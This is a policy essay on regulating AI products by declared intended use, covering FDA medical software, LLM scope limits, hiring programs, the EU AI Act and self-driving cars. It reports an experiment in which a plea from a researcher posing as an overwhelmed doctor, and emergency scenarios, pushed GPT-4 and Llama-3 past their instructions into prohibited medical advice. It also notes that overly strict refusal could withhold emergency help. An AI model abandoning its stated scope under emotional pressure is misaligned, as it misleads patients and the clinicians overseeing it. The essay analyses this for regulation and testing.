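ONC's reference to the FDA is less convincing. The FDA does not review exempt software, and in January it announced that it would oversee less software. Makers still have a reason to disclose, because an exemption depends on doctors being able to review the basis of a recommendation, and the FDA recommends publishing much of the same information to help them do so. But this guidance is not binding, and a maker that considers its software exempt sends nothing to the FDA, so the agency would not normally see whether the disclosure was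 adequate.

Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 items into their purchase contracts, to require them again after each model update, and to record how often staff override the software. To show why such records matter, it cites a Medicare pilot in which software helps decide whether to authorise treatments in advance. In Texas the software approved 62% of requests. Clinicians reviewed the rest and approved more than half of them, raising the total to 84%. These figures became public only because the government kept them and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued to obtain them.

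A large health system can probably insist on such terms, but a small hospital that accepts the vendor's standard contract for its record software may not be able to.

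## Certifying a narrow use of a general-purpose model

Software that expands into giving medical advice usually gains its functions one at a time, but a product built on a large language model has many of them from the start. If a hospital installs such a product only to summarise discharge notes, the model can also suggest a diagnosis or work out a dose. A regulator that certifies the product only for summarising needs to know what stops it from doing these other tasks.

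### Whether written instructions keep a model in scope

The easiest limit to impose is a set of written instructions that the model receives before each conversation. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested how well such instructions work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3, in versions from May and October 2024. They told each model that it was a decision support tool without FDA authorisation, and that it could inform a health professional's judgement but not direct it, least of all in an emergency.

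The five scenarios covered cardiology, family medicine, immunology, neurology and psychiatry. In each, the researchers asked about preventive care, then described an emergency such as a cardiac arrest or an opioid overdose, and finally posed as an overwhelmed junior doctor pleading for help. They ran every scenario five times, which gave 25 replies per model to each kind of request. They repeated the test with 48 examples from the FDA's guidance added to the instructions. They counted a reply as "device-like" if it did something the instructions prohibited, such as naming a specific treatment in an emergency.

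| Request | GPT-4, instructions only | GPT-4, with examples | Llama-3, instructions only | Llama-3, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| Plea for help | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

The instructions worked for routine questions but failed in emergencies, where adding examples did not change the overall rate of device-like replies. After the plea, Llama-3 gave such replies more often with the examples than without them. Even where the recorded rate was zero, Llama-3 began to give device-like advice in four of its 25 replies about preventive care, then replaced the text with an apology, so a quick reader could have seen the advice.

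Newer models have long since replaced both of these, so the percentages are weak evidence about products on sale now. The FDA has also replaced the 2022 guidance that the researchers used, though it still treats software for urgent decisions as a device. The finding that clear, detailed instructions can fail still applies, so a regulator would need to see the instructions tested on the model inside the product.

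Weissman and colleagues' judgment that all the models' suggestions were clinically appropriate is hard to accept, because in their own examples Llama-3's advice for a severe allergic reaction, a stroke and an opioid overdose included giving aspirin. Aspirin doesn't treat an allergic reaction or an overdose, and it can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding. Much of the other advice was what any bystander should do, such as calling an ambulance or giving naloxone, which reverses an opioid overdose. A model that followed its instructions strictly might have withheld that advice. A limit on scope therefore needs an exception for emergencies, and recognising an emergency is a medical function that somebody has to test.

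### How many tests a scope limit needs

Suppose a product goes outside its scope in a share *p* of conversations. The chance that *n* test conversations all stay within scope is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*,

so after *n* clean tests a regulator can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. The 25 clean replies about preventive care are compatible with a true rate as high as 11%. To show that a product goes out of scope less than once in 1,000 conversations, a company would need about 3,000 clean tests.

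The estimate assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones. A patient who wants a larger dose can keep rephrasing the request. If each attempt had a 5% chance of working, and the attempts were independent, a patient who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Thousands of tests with cooperative users would not reveal this risk.

### UpDoc and the fixed protocol

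A company can avoid much of this difficulty by letting the model decide very little. UpDoc, an app that the FDA (2025) cleared on 23 December 2025, helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* explains that a language model handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm sets the dose.

A doctor first enters a treatment plan with the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose target and the rules for adjusting the dose. The patient reports readings, meals, doses taken and symptoms by keypad, chat or voice. The software then calculates the next dose from the doctor's settings. Unless the doctor chooses otherwise, it can change a dose by no more than 20%. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the software locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

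In this design, the model may be able to discuss heart failure, but the doctor's plan and the algorithm determine the dose, so the scope of the dosing does not depend on whether the model follows its instructions. The FDA's public documents do not describe how the app replies when a patient asks about something outside its intended use.

The weak point is the algorithm's input. If the voice interface recorded a glucose reading of 118 as 180, the software would treat a reading within the usual target as too high, which could contribute to a dose increase. Some part of the system must also determine whether "I feel a bit shaky" matches a symptom in the plan. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* contains no figures on how accurately the system records what patients say. The company did no clinical testing and relied instead on software, cybersecurity and usability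 tests, and on a comparison with d-Nav, an older insulin app that patients use by keypad. The review took 85 days, compared with a median of 134 for AI devices cleared through 510(k).

The claim that UpDoc is the first certified device built on a language model comes from the company, which, according to McGuireWoods, announced in June 2026 the first cleared software with "patient-facing" language models. The clearance letter, the company's summary and the FDA's decision summary do not mention AI or a language model, and FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists the app as a drug dose calculator. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* reports that in the company's patents, a language model runs the dialogue and a clinical algorithm holds the dosing rules.

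Yet in September 2026 a spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not authorised any device enabled by generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or other content. Both accounts could be true, because in 2024 the FDA reserved that description for devices in which generative models are "integral to the device's output or functionality", as DataGuidance reported. If UpDoc's output is the dose, the conversation is only a way of entering data, and the app may fall outside the definition. This is an inference from the definition, and it is open to challenge because talking to patients is one of the app's main functions.

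UpDoc also has a change control plan that lets it add insulin products, languages and data sources, as long as the dosing logic stays fixed and imported readings match manual entries exactly. The published list of allowed changes does not mention replacing or updating the language model. According to *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device*, a blog post by the vendor IntuitionLabs, UpDoc said in 2024 that its early platform ran on models from OpenAI and Google. If UpDoc still uses outside models, a supplier could change the part of the product that processes what the patient says, and the public record does not show how UpDoc would test the result.

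UpDoc is good evidence that a general-purpose model can be kept within a declared scope when older software makes the medical decision, but much weaker evidence for products in which the model makes that decision. The design also gives up some of the model's value, because the app has to stop when an unexpected symptom comes up, which is where a flexible adviser might help most.

### The FDA's two measures of risk

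FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper from August 2026, covers products that let the model do more. It is neither guidance nor policy, and it leaves open whether the law already allows the approaches it describes. The paper starts from the agency's normal practice of testing software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs. For generative AI, the FDA wrote, "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

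The FDA proposes to place each function on a grid by how independently the software acts and how much harm could follow if somebody relied on a wrong output. Independence runs from giving information, through telling the user what to do and acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives the agency's examples, four of which are in the table.

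| | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advises the user | Hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash | Whether chest pain needs emergency care |
| Acts alone | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

The company's intended-use statement would then have to cover the task, patients, users, setting and how independently the software acts. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not move a product down the grid if the rest of the answer contained instructions for the patient. Products for patients might rank higher than those for clinicians, because patients are less able to check the output.

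A fracture detector would keep the same place on such a grid as long as its maker didn't change it, but a conversation can move within minutes. A user might begin by asking what a blood pressure reading means and end by asking whether to stop a medicine. The FDA's answer is to judge whole realistic conversations instead of single replies. That is sensible, but somebody has to decide which conversations are realistic, and a company will know much more about that after a year on the market than before launch.

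Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the grid to ISO 14971, the risk management standard, which weighs the probability of harm against its severity. The grid uses independence in place of probability because the more independently a program runs, the fewer people are there to catch its mistakes. This substitute is imperfect, since an autonomous program that is almost always right could cause less harm than a supervised one that is often wrong, particularly if the supervisors have stopped looking closely.

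Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA also did not settle which functions are devices, how much evidence each part of the grid requires, or how the grid relates to classes I, II and III.

### Testing a product as if it were a clinician

Before a doctor can practise, medical schools and licensing bodies examine a sample of her knowledge and watch her work under supervision, without testing her on every case she might meet. The FDA is considering a similar "competency-based" approach to generative AI, with benchmarks first and clinical confirmation afterwards. It would test the finished product as patients or clinicians will use it, not the underlying model alone. Innolitics lists ten elements that the benchmarks might cover.

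| Group | Elements |
|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies; staying within scope; admitting uncertainty and deferring to clinicians |
| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge; gathering information; calculations such as doses; communication |
| Generalisability | Consistent answers when the wording changes or the test is repeated; performance in different groups of patients |
| Acting on its own | Planning steps, noticing errors in the tools it uses, and pausing for a human before doing anything irreversible |

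Under the element on scope, a company would measure how well its product stays within the label, as it measures sensitivity. Testers would use hostile prompts, instructions hidden in material that the model reads, emotional manipulation like the junior doctor's plea in the 2024 experiment, and long conversations that drift off the subject. A product that refused too much would also fail, which addresses the problem of the withheld ambulance.

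The questions in a public benchmark may have been in the model's training data, in which case a high score proves little. The FDA acknowledges this and wants people independent of both the device company and the model's developer to judge the answers. A language model used as the judge would also need to be independent of both.

Clinical confirmation could take five forms, in increasing order of rigour:

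- **Retrospective evaluation:** the company runs the product on records of past patients.
- **Shadow deployment:** the product runs during real care, but its outputs do not reach the people giving that care.
- **Standardised patients:** trained actors present symptoms to the product.
- **Clinician adjudication:** clinicians judge how the product handled real cases.
- **Prospective study:** the company follows patients while the product is in use, sometimes in a randomised trial.

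The FDA does not expect every product to need a prospective study. It has not settled how many cases the other kinds of study need, and it has asked for advice.

Open-ended questions often have no single right answer, so the FDA suggests comparing the product with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". DHInsights notes that "good enough" is hard to define, since human clinicians do not lose their licences after a fixed number of errors. A product that matched the median clinician would be worse than about half of them. It could still help patients who otherwise see nobody, but it could mean worse care for those in a specialist clinic, so the right comparison depends on the setting in the intended-use statement. A single product may also repeat the same mistake in every hospital that uses it, whereas mistakes vary from doctor to doctor.

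### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring afterwards

The FDA also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty about a product before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Companies might repeat the original benchmarks at intervals, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for drift. Only four months earlier, the agency had cited the limits of monitoring as a reason for refusing Harrison.ai's petition.

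Innolitics, which advises device companies and favors this exchange, argues that a study before sale tests one version of the model on one group of patients, months before launch. The study costs a great deal before the company has earned anything, and it cannot reveal failures that nobody thought to test for, whereas monitoring can. Errors are also easier to notice in text than in images. When a fracture detector misses a break, nothing on the screen looks wrong, but a clinician who reads a transcript can often see that the advice was bad.

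Clinicians would have to read many transcripts to find rare dangerous answers. If one answer in 1,000 is dangerous and they review 500 a month, they have a 61% chance of finding none in a given month. By the formula for clean tests, they would have to read about 3,000 to be 95% sure of seeing one. They might also need to know what happened to the patients, because advice to stay at home with a headache can look reasonable even if the patient had a brain bleed.

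Lenz doubts that the FDA will go through with it. Its guidance on weighing benefits and risks already allows data collected after sale to fill gaps, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to use that option. She adds that the controls after sale may require new legal powers, while the tests before sale appear to fit existing procedures. A small pilot of the idea, called TEMPO, already lets companies collect data from real use without authorisation before sale, according to MedTech Dive. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy by phone with an AI voice agent.

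### When the supplier changes the model

Change control plans assume the maker of a device decides when to change it. A company that rents a language model from a supplier may not have that control. The supplier can update the model for reasons unrelated to medicine, and the device then contains a different component from the one the FDA reviewed. According to Covington, the agency asked what companies could do about this and mentioned contracts and technical controls as possibilities.

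A company can ask its supplier to keep it on one fixed version of the model and to give notice of changes. That helps until the supplier retires the version. Innolitics has suggested repeating a fixed set of tests every night to detect unannounced changes by the next morning. This would catch a large change but could miss a small rise in rare errors, which are so infrequent that clinicians would need thousands of transcripts to find one. A company that did notice a fault would still need an alternative, such as an older version or a fallback without the model.

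The FDA also suggested a voluntary file in which a model's developer would give the agency confidential information. It might cover the model's design, the source of its training data, known failures in health care, results for different groups of patients, and a commitment to announce updates. With the developer's permission, a device company could refer to the file without seeing its contents. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, compared this to a gelatine capsule manufacturer giving its recipe to the FDA but not to the drug company that uses the capsules. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), filing would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device company would still have to prove its own product safe and effective.

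The analogy is weaker for the commitment to announce updates, because a capsule recipe changes less often than a commercial language model. The FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". Medical device companies account for a small part of a large developer's business, and a voluntary file brings the developer paperwork and scrutiny. Device companies could create an incentive by choosing suppliers who had filed, but only if a file made reviews of their own devices noticeably easier.

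### How the comments divided

The FDA received more than 500 comments offering competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the comments came from patients, health care providers and device companies. Vaidya reported that provider groups want developers to be accountable for safety and performance.

In the most detailed business response, *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes as a guide to evidence but opposes turning them into a new system of classes. It asks for objective criteria and worked examples, because two companies could otherwise place similar products differently. It also warns that sharp steps in the requirements would tempt companies to design products to fit a boundary rather than to address the risk. The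 FDA's unclear time limit for risk scores suggests that this worry is reasonable.

The Chamber disagrees with the FDA about products for patients and would not presume that they are riskier. An app that collects questions for a future appointment is safer than one that tells a patient to change a dose today, whoever the user is. The Chamber also objects to the word "competency", which in its view implies that the software has general, human-like ability. It would rather have companies prove that their software can perform particular tasks under a defined intended use. Here the business lobby is defending the traditional device method, which the FDA is considering loosening.

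The American Hospital Association has pushed the other way. In response to an earlier FDA request, it complained that 510(k) limits how many indications a company can seek at one time, according to 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight*. It suggested that detailed monitoring plans could speed up clearance for systems that keep acquiring new uses. That would suit general-purpose models, but it would weaken the link between each use and the evidence for it. Hospitals would then be relying on monitoring that provider groups want others to do.

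The disagreement over legal powers was already present after the FDA's advisory meeting in November 2024. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported that the device lobby AdvaMed argued the agency's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the FDA's pathways updated. Healthcare Dive reported that in the separate consultation on monitoring AI devices, patients asked for stronger reporting and companies opposed new requirements.

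### Licensing AI like a clinician

Some researchers would go further than the FDA and replace certification by use with something closer to a professional licence. Eglovitch reports that the FDA cited two recent papers that found generative AI "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for current device rules. The papers propose training standards, licensing examinations, supervised practice, periodic re-examination and public reporting. According to Innolitics, the works cited include a licensing framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel, published in JAMA in 2026.

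A licence is attractive because it covers a field of practice, as a doctor's does, so nobody has to list every question in advance. Weissman and colleagues reach a similar idea from their experiment, suggesting that the FDA might need a route for "generalized" decision support if a model will answer questions outside any single indication. They also mention approving the company instead of each product, but concede that nobody knows how best to assess safety and effectiveness across such broad use.

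Passing an examination is weaker evidence of competence for a language model than for a doctor. A doctor has also spent years treating patients under supervision, so examiners can assume many abilities that they do not test. They cannot assume these of a language model, which may do well on hard questions and still recommend aspirin for an overdose. Doctors also change slowly, whereas a supplier can replace a model overnight, and the licence would then cover a system that had never been examined.

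The legal obstacles are at least as large. The FDA regulates devices, not the practice of medicine, and the states license doctors. A model's licence to practise medicine could therefore come from the states, each with its own rules, or from a new federal system that Congress would have to create. A medical board can suspend a doctor who harms patients, and the threat affects how she works. Suspending a model would affect the company that sells it and every clinic that depends on it, so legislators would have to decide who is answerable for the model's mistakes.

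The FDA's own proposal adopts the examination and supervised practice from this idea but still requires a stated intended use. That seems the better combination for now, because a product for managing blood pressure can face broad tests of knowledge, judgement and scope without gaining permission to treat anything else. The approach becomes harder to defend as the intended use widens, since a statement such as "answers patients' questions about their health" would formally satisfy the law but exclude almost nothing.

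### Chatbots without a declared medical use

General-purpose chatbots carry disclaimers against medical use, which Weissman and colleagues say is why the FDA does not regulate most of them. People use them for medical purposes anyway. A review, *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, describes growing public use for health decisions. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, German doctors training in general practice told interviewers that they used language models to check their diagnoses and find ones they had not considered, though the interviews are not evidence of how common this is. MedTech Dive mentions a study in which nearly a quarter of people who used language models had used them for mental health.

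Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argue that ChatGPT Health is an unregulated medical device and that the FDA should intervene. They contend that its intended use includes diagnosis from symptoms and referral, and that it lacks real safeguards against wider use. American law partly supports this argument, because a disclaimer does not settle a product's intended use and the exemption for decision support does not cover software for patients. The FDA could regulate a product made specifically for health questions more easily than a general chatbot that also answers them. The company could reply that it offers general information, and the FDA would then have to dispute particular features and answers.

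As long as that question stays open, the rules burden companies that accept a narrow scope the most. UpDoc's app has to lock when a patient reports a symptom outside the doctor's plan, but the patient can ask a chatbot about the same symptom and get an answer. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, says most generative AI tools now on the market are avoiding regulated functions until the FDA clarifies what it will require. A general assistant that also answers questions about insulin would be cheaper for a company to launch than a certified insulin app.

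## Applying the device model outside medicine

In most other fields, a company can sell AI for a narrow task without asking a regulator first. Lawmakers could extend the device rules to those fields, but the rules rely on people and institutions that medicine already had. Software that ranks job applicants is a useful test of whether the rules can work elsewhere, because it does one narrow task, employers already use it, and its mistakes can keep people from getting a job.

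### What medicine has and hiring lacks

| What certification relies on | Medicine | Hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed users | Doctors, who can lose their licence | Recruiters and managers, who need none |
| Measurable outcomes | Later scans, biopsies, deaths | The work of the people hired, but nothing for those turned away |
| Incident reports | Makers must report deaths and serious injuries | Applicants rarely learn why an employer turned them down |
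| Inspectors | The FDA or a notified body examines most products above the lowest class | The EU will let makers assess themselves |
| Liability | Claims against doctors, hospitals and makers | Discrimination claims, mostly against employers |
| Buyers who ask for the certificate | Hospitals, and insurers that pay for cleared products | Few employers |

Licensing doctors matters partly because it sets a standard for medical software. *CORE-MD clinical risk score for regulatory evaluation of artificial intelligence-based medical device* (Rademakers, Biasin and colleagues, 2025) compares a diagnostic program to a clinical colleague, whom doctors trust because of a verified licence, training and experience. It proposes that developers offer similar proof for a notified body to verify. Nobody verifies recruiters in this way, so a regulator of hiring software would have no agreed human standard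 to hold it to.

Software makers are starting to face liability. In 2024 a federal court in California allowed Derek Mobley, a rejected job applicant, to sue the software company Workday as an agent of the employers that used its screening tools. But applicants are only likely to bring such suits if they suspect that software played a part in their rejection.

New York City has tried to create demand for audits. Since July 2023, employers there that use automated hiring tools must have them independently audited for race and sex bias every year and publish the results. In the 2024 study *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits for 18. The others may not have broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their software.

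### A statement of use for a hiring program

An intended-use statement for an imaginary hiring program might read as follows:

> The program sorts applications for full-time warehouse jobs at an employer's sites in Ireland into three bands, according to how well the applicant's experience and qualifications match the employer's written list of requirements. It accepts the employer's own form, completed in English. Recruiters who have completed the maker's training use the bands to decide which applications to read first. The program is not for deciding whom to reject or for sorting applications for apprenticeships or management jobs.

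This statement covers the counterparts of the six items that van Leeuwen and colleagues looked for in device statements, and it is more exact than most of those they collected. But its first sentence about how people use the program would probably be untrue in practice.

The program is a triage tool, like the software that flags suspected strokes, but nobody has to read the whole queue. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 20 warehouse jobs and the recruiters have time to read 150 applications. If they start with the top band of 200, they won't finish it, and 850 applications will go unread. The order of the queue then decides who is rejected, although the statement rules that out.

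The maker also has to choose what to claim. It could claim only that the bands match the employer's list, which two recruiters could check by grading a sample of applications. Employers would rather know whether the program finds people who will do the job well, which is much harder to test. If the employer hires 20 people from the top band and 15 of them are doing well a year later, the program has something like a positive predictive value of 75%. To calculate sensitivity, the maker would need to know how many of the 980 applicants who were not hired would also have done well.

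Hospitals have a similar problem with patients whom a program has cleared, but they can scan some of them again, whereas an employer cannot hire 980 extra people to see how they do. The nearest substitute is to interview a random sample from the lower bands, without telling the interviewers which band each applicant was in. If the interviewers judged nine of 50 worth hiring, the true share of suitable applicants could be anywhere from about 10% to 31%, or about 80 to 250 of the 800 people in those bands. This estimate still depends on the interviewers' opinions, and if the maker trained the program on their past choices, the program and the interviewers could share a bias.

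Discrimination is easier to measure, at least for large employers. Under guidelines that US agencies adopted in 1978, a selection rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate generally counted as evidence of discrimination. If the program puts 20% of male applicants in the top band, it would have to put at least 16% of women there to pass. With 40 women applying, a program that treated both sexes alike would put eight of them in the top band on average. By chance, it would put six or fewer there, and so fail the test, about 29% of the time. With 400 women, it would fail about 2% of the time.

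Passing New York's audit does not show that a program works. A lottery would pass if enough people applied, because it would treat men and women equally. Device regulators ask companies to show that a product is safe and that it works, but New York's audits cover only something like safety.

### A change plan and a surveillance plan

A change plan could allow the maker to retrain the program on recent applications and add job titles to its vocabulary. Before each release, the maker would compare the new version with the original and the previous one on 2,000 applications that recruiters had graded without seeing the program's results. The plan would also limit how far any group's selection rate could fall. The maker would need a new assessment to cover other jobs, other languages or video interviews.

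The plan would not cover changes that employers make. The employer writes the list of requirements, so the program works differently for each vacancy even if the maker changes nothing. If an employer added "five years of continuous experience", the program would rank parents who had taken leave lower. The maker could restrict employers to requirements it had already tested, but many employers would then find the program less useful.

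Retraining causes another problem if recruiters read only the top band, because the program's new training data will contain decisions only about people it had already ranked highly. A fracture detector avoids this if radiologists label its training images without seeing its output. The hiring program would need a steady supply of applications that recruiters had read in random order, at the employer's expense.

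For surveillance, the maker could count each month how many people from each group reached each band, collect the results of the random interviews, and give applicants an address for complaints. Few applicants would probably complain, because rejected applicants apply elsewhere. They can't learn much about the tool from one rejection, just as a patient can't from one missed fracture, and they never meet to compare results.

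To check for bias, the maker also needs data on ethnicity, disability and other sensitive matters, which European privacy law restricts. The EU eased these restrictions in July 2026 with a package of amendments to its AI Act, published on EUR-Lex. A provider (the company legally responsible for a system) may now use sensitive data to detect and correct bias in a high-risk system if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Deletion protects applicants, but it could make a system's slow decline over several years harder to trace.

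### What the EU AI Act borrows

The AI Act applies much of the device method to hiring and other fields. *Article 3*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk site, bases a system's intended purpose on the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents, which closely resembles the definition in device law. The Act also covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. A recruiter who rejects applicants in the lower bands without reading their applications is a clear example. The maker of the warehouse program could therefore not rely on its disclaimer and would have to address that risk in the program's design and instructions.

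Providers of high-risk systems must test and document them, and monitor them after sale. Under *Article 72* (AI Act Service Desk), providers must collect performance data "actively and systematically" for as long as the system is in use, a stronger duty than the FDA places on most 510(k) devices. Deployers, the organisations that use the system, may provide this data. A separate article requires them to inform the provider "where relevant", but an employer and a software maker could easily disagree about what that covers. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans is due by 2 September 2027, and the July amendments made its template voluntary.

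The main difference from device law is who does the checking. Among the fields that the Act lists as high-risk in their own right, only biometric systems currently involve an outside assessor. A maker of hiring software will assess its own product and sign its own declaration, as the makers of British class I devices do. National authorities can inspect the file later, but they must choose which files to request. A hospital's main reason to trust a device certificate is that someone other than the seller has examined the evidence, and a buyer of hiring software would not have that reason.

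### When the rules begin

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the July amendments postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 in fields such as employment, education and biometrics. For AI inside products that already have their own safety law, including medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

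The EU AI Act will apply to systems already on sale before December 2027 only if their design changes significantly after that date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A maker that sells one copy of a hiring program before the deadline can therefore go on selling the same version without any assessment. The exemption avoids a rush of paperwork, but it also gives makers a reason to launch early and then avoid significant improvements, which would end the exemption. An unchanged model would become less accurate as jobs and applicants changed.

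The future of medical devices under the Act is still uncertain. Products covered by the laws in Section A of Annex I must meet the Act's high-risk requirements as well as their own sector's rules. For products in Section B, most of the Act does not apply directly, and the EU has to write equivalent requirements into the sector's own law. The July amendments moved machinery to Section B and required the Commission to write those requirements by August 2028, but medical devices stayed in Section A. According to the *AI Digital Health Newsletter* of MedTech Europe, the industry's lobby group, Parliament had wanted a single route for medical devices, but the member states' position prevailed.

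The Commission reopened the question in December 2025 with a separate bill to revise device law, which would move medical devices to Section B. According to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, the high-risk requirements would then apply only if the Commission adopted a further act to bring them in. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee kept most of the proposal. The full Parliament was due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026), and the member states must also agree.

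Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), a campaign paper against an earlier version of the move, warned that devices would keep the high-risk label without meaningful high-risk duties. That warning is too strong if it refers to safety as a whole, because device law already requires clinical evidence and outside inspection. The protections at risk are those that the AI Act adds, such as specific rules on bias and robustness. As a compromise, the amended Act requires the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 which of the Act's duties can lapse for particular products, and duties can lapse only where the sector's own law protects people equally well.

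### Who becomes responsible for a new use

The AI Act differs most from device law when somebody uses a product for a new purpose. A doctor who uses a device off-label is still only its user. But under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, anyone who changes the intended purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, including testing, documentation and monitoring. The rule explicitly covers general-purpose systems.

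CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* describes an employee who screens CVs with Microsoft's Copilot assistant, although Microsoft forbids using it to filter job applications. The employer might then become the provider of a high-risk system without knowing it. A lawyer quoted in the article calls these provisions a potential "massive time bomb".

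The employee's action may not be enough. The Act defines intended purpose by the provider's documents, so on a literal reading, misuse such as pasting a CV into a chatbot does not change it. But if misuse never counted, the rule would miss the most likely way for a general assistant to end up in hiring. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, adds that the intended purpose of general-purpose systems, and of agents that act on their own, can be hard to discern.

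There is a good case for treating an employer more strictly than a doctor. A doctor who uses a device off-label is licensed and decides for one patient. An employer that repurposes a chatbot to screen CVs has no such licence and owes applicants no comparable duty of care. The employer is also the only party that knows about the new use.

The employer may not be able to carry out these duties. The original provider must normally give the new one enough technical documentation to assess compliance, tell it about known failures and let it test the system. Since July, providers that fail to do this can face fines. But none of this applies if the original provider has clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. In the Copilot example, Microsoft's ban could leave the employer with the duties but without the documents. A firm with 30 staff could not seriously test a large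 language model for bias, so its only realistic option would be to stop using Copilot this way.

A company that deliberately builds a hiring product on someone else's model is better placed, because Article 25 of the EU AI Act requires it to have a written agreement with the supplier about the information and technical access it needs. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. The FDA's discussion paper proposed only a voluntary file for the same purpose.

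### Cars that refuse to drive themselves

Carmakers can sometimes prevent use outside the declared scope instead of assigning responsibility for it afterwards. A driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions it was designed for, including roads, speeds and weather. UN Regulation No. 157, an international rule on cars that keep themselves in lane, originally limited such systems to 60 km/h and to roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a physical barrier between opposing traffic. German authorities approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot under this rule in December 2021, and a later amendment raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h.

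The car must detect when it is about to leave the permitted conditions and prompt the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car stops itself. It also records when the system was on and when it prompted the driver, so an investigator can find out whether the system was in use before a crash.

A crash in Florida in May 2016 showed why the lock matters. A driver died when his Tesla, with Autopilot on, hit a lorry crossing the highway. Tesla had designed Autopilot for highways without crossings, but he could also use it on other roads. In 2017 the US National Transportation Safety Board recommended that manufacturers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

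Locks suit driving software because sensors and maps can check most of the conditions and the software performs the whole task. A hiring program could block applications in the wrong language or for the wrong job, but it could not detect what a recruiter thought on seeing an applicant in the lowest band. Its maker could still build a partial lock, such as one that blocks a rejection letter until somebody has opened the application, though a hurried recruiter could open 850 applications without reading them.

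A lock also does not ensure that a system behaves safely within the permitted conditions. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco was driving on a street its permit covered when another car knocked a pedestrian into its path. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about six metres. California suspended the permit within weeks.

Rare failures of this kind are hard to rule out by testing. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, uses the American rate of about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. By the same 3/*n* rule that applies to clean test conversations, a self-driving fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. But car regulators know when a crash happens and can find out how many miles the fleet has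 driven, so they have the numerator and denominator of a failure rate, which the FDA's device reports lack. A regulator of hiring software would have neither unless employers had to supply them.

### An "FDA for AI"

These differences between sectors affect an older debate about whether AI needs its own FDA. Andrew Tutt's 2017 article *An FDA for Algorithms* proposed a new American agency that would sort algorithms into classes, keep some off the market until trials showed they were safe and effective, and restrict how people used them. Tutt argued that criminal law and lawsuits could not cope with complex algorithms, whose harms are hard to foresee and trace. Hiring is an example that supports his argument, because applicants cannot sue over a ranking they never learn about.

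The best objection to a single agency for algorithms is that it would have to judge unrelated kinds of harm. FDA reviewers can ask whether each product benefits patients. An agency for algorithms would have to assess both discrimination in hiring and car crashes, which sector regulators already understand better. Tutt could answer that sector regulators lack people who understand software. A central technical staff that helped existing regulators would address that concern without moving decisions to a new agency.

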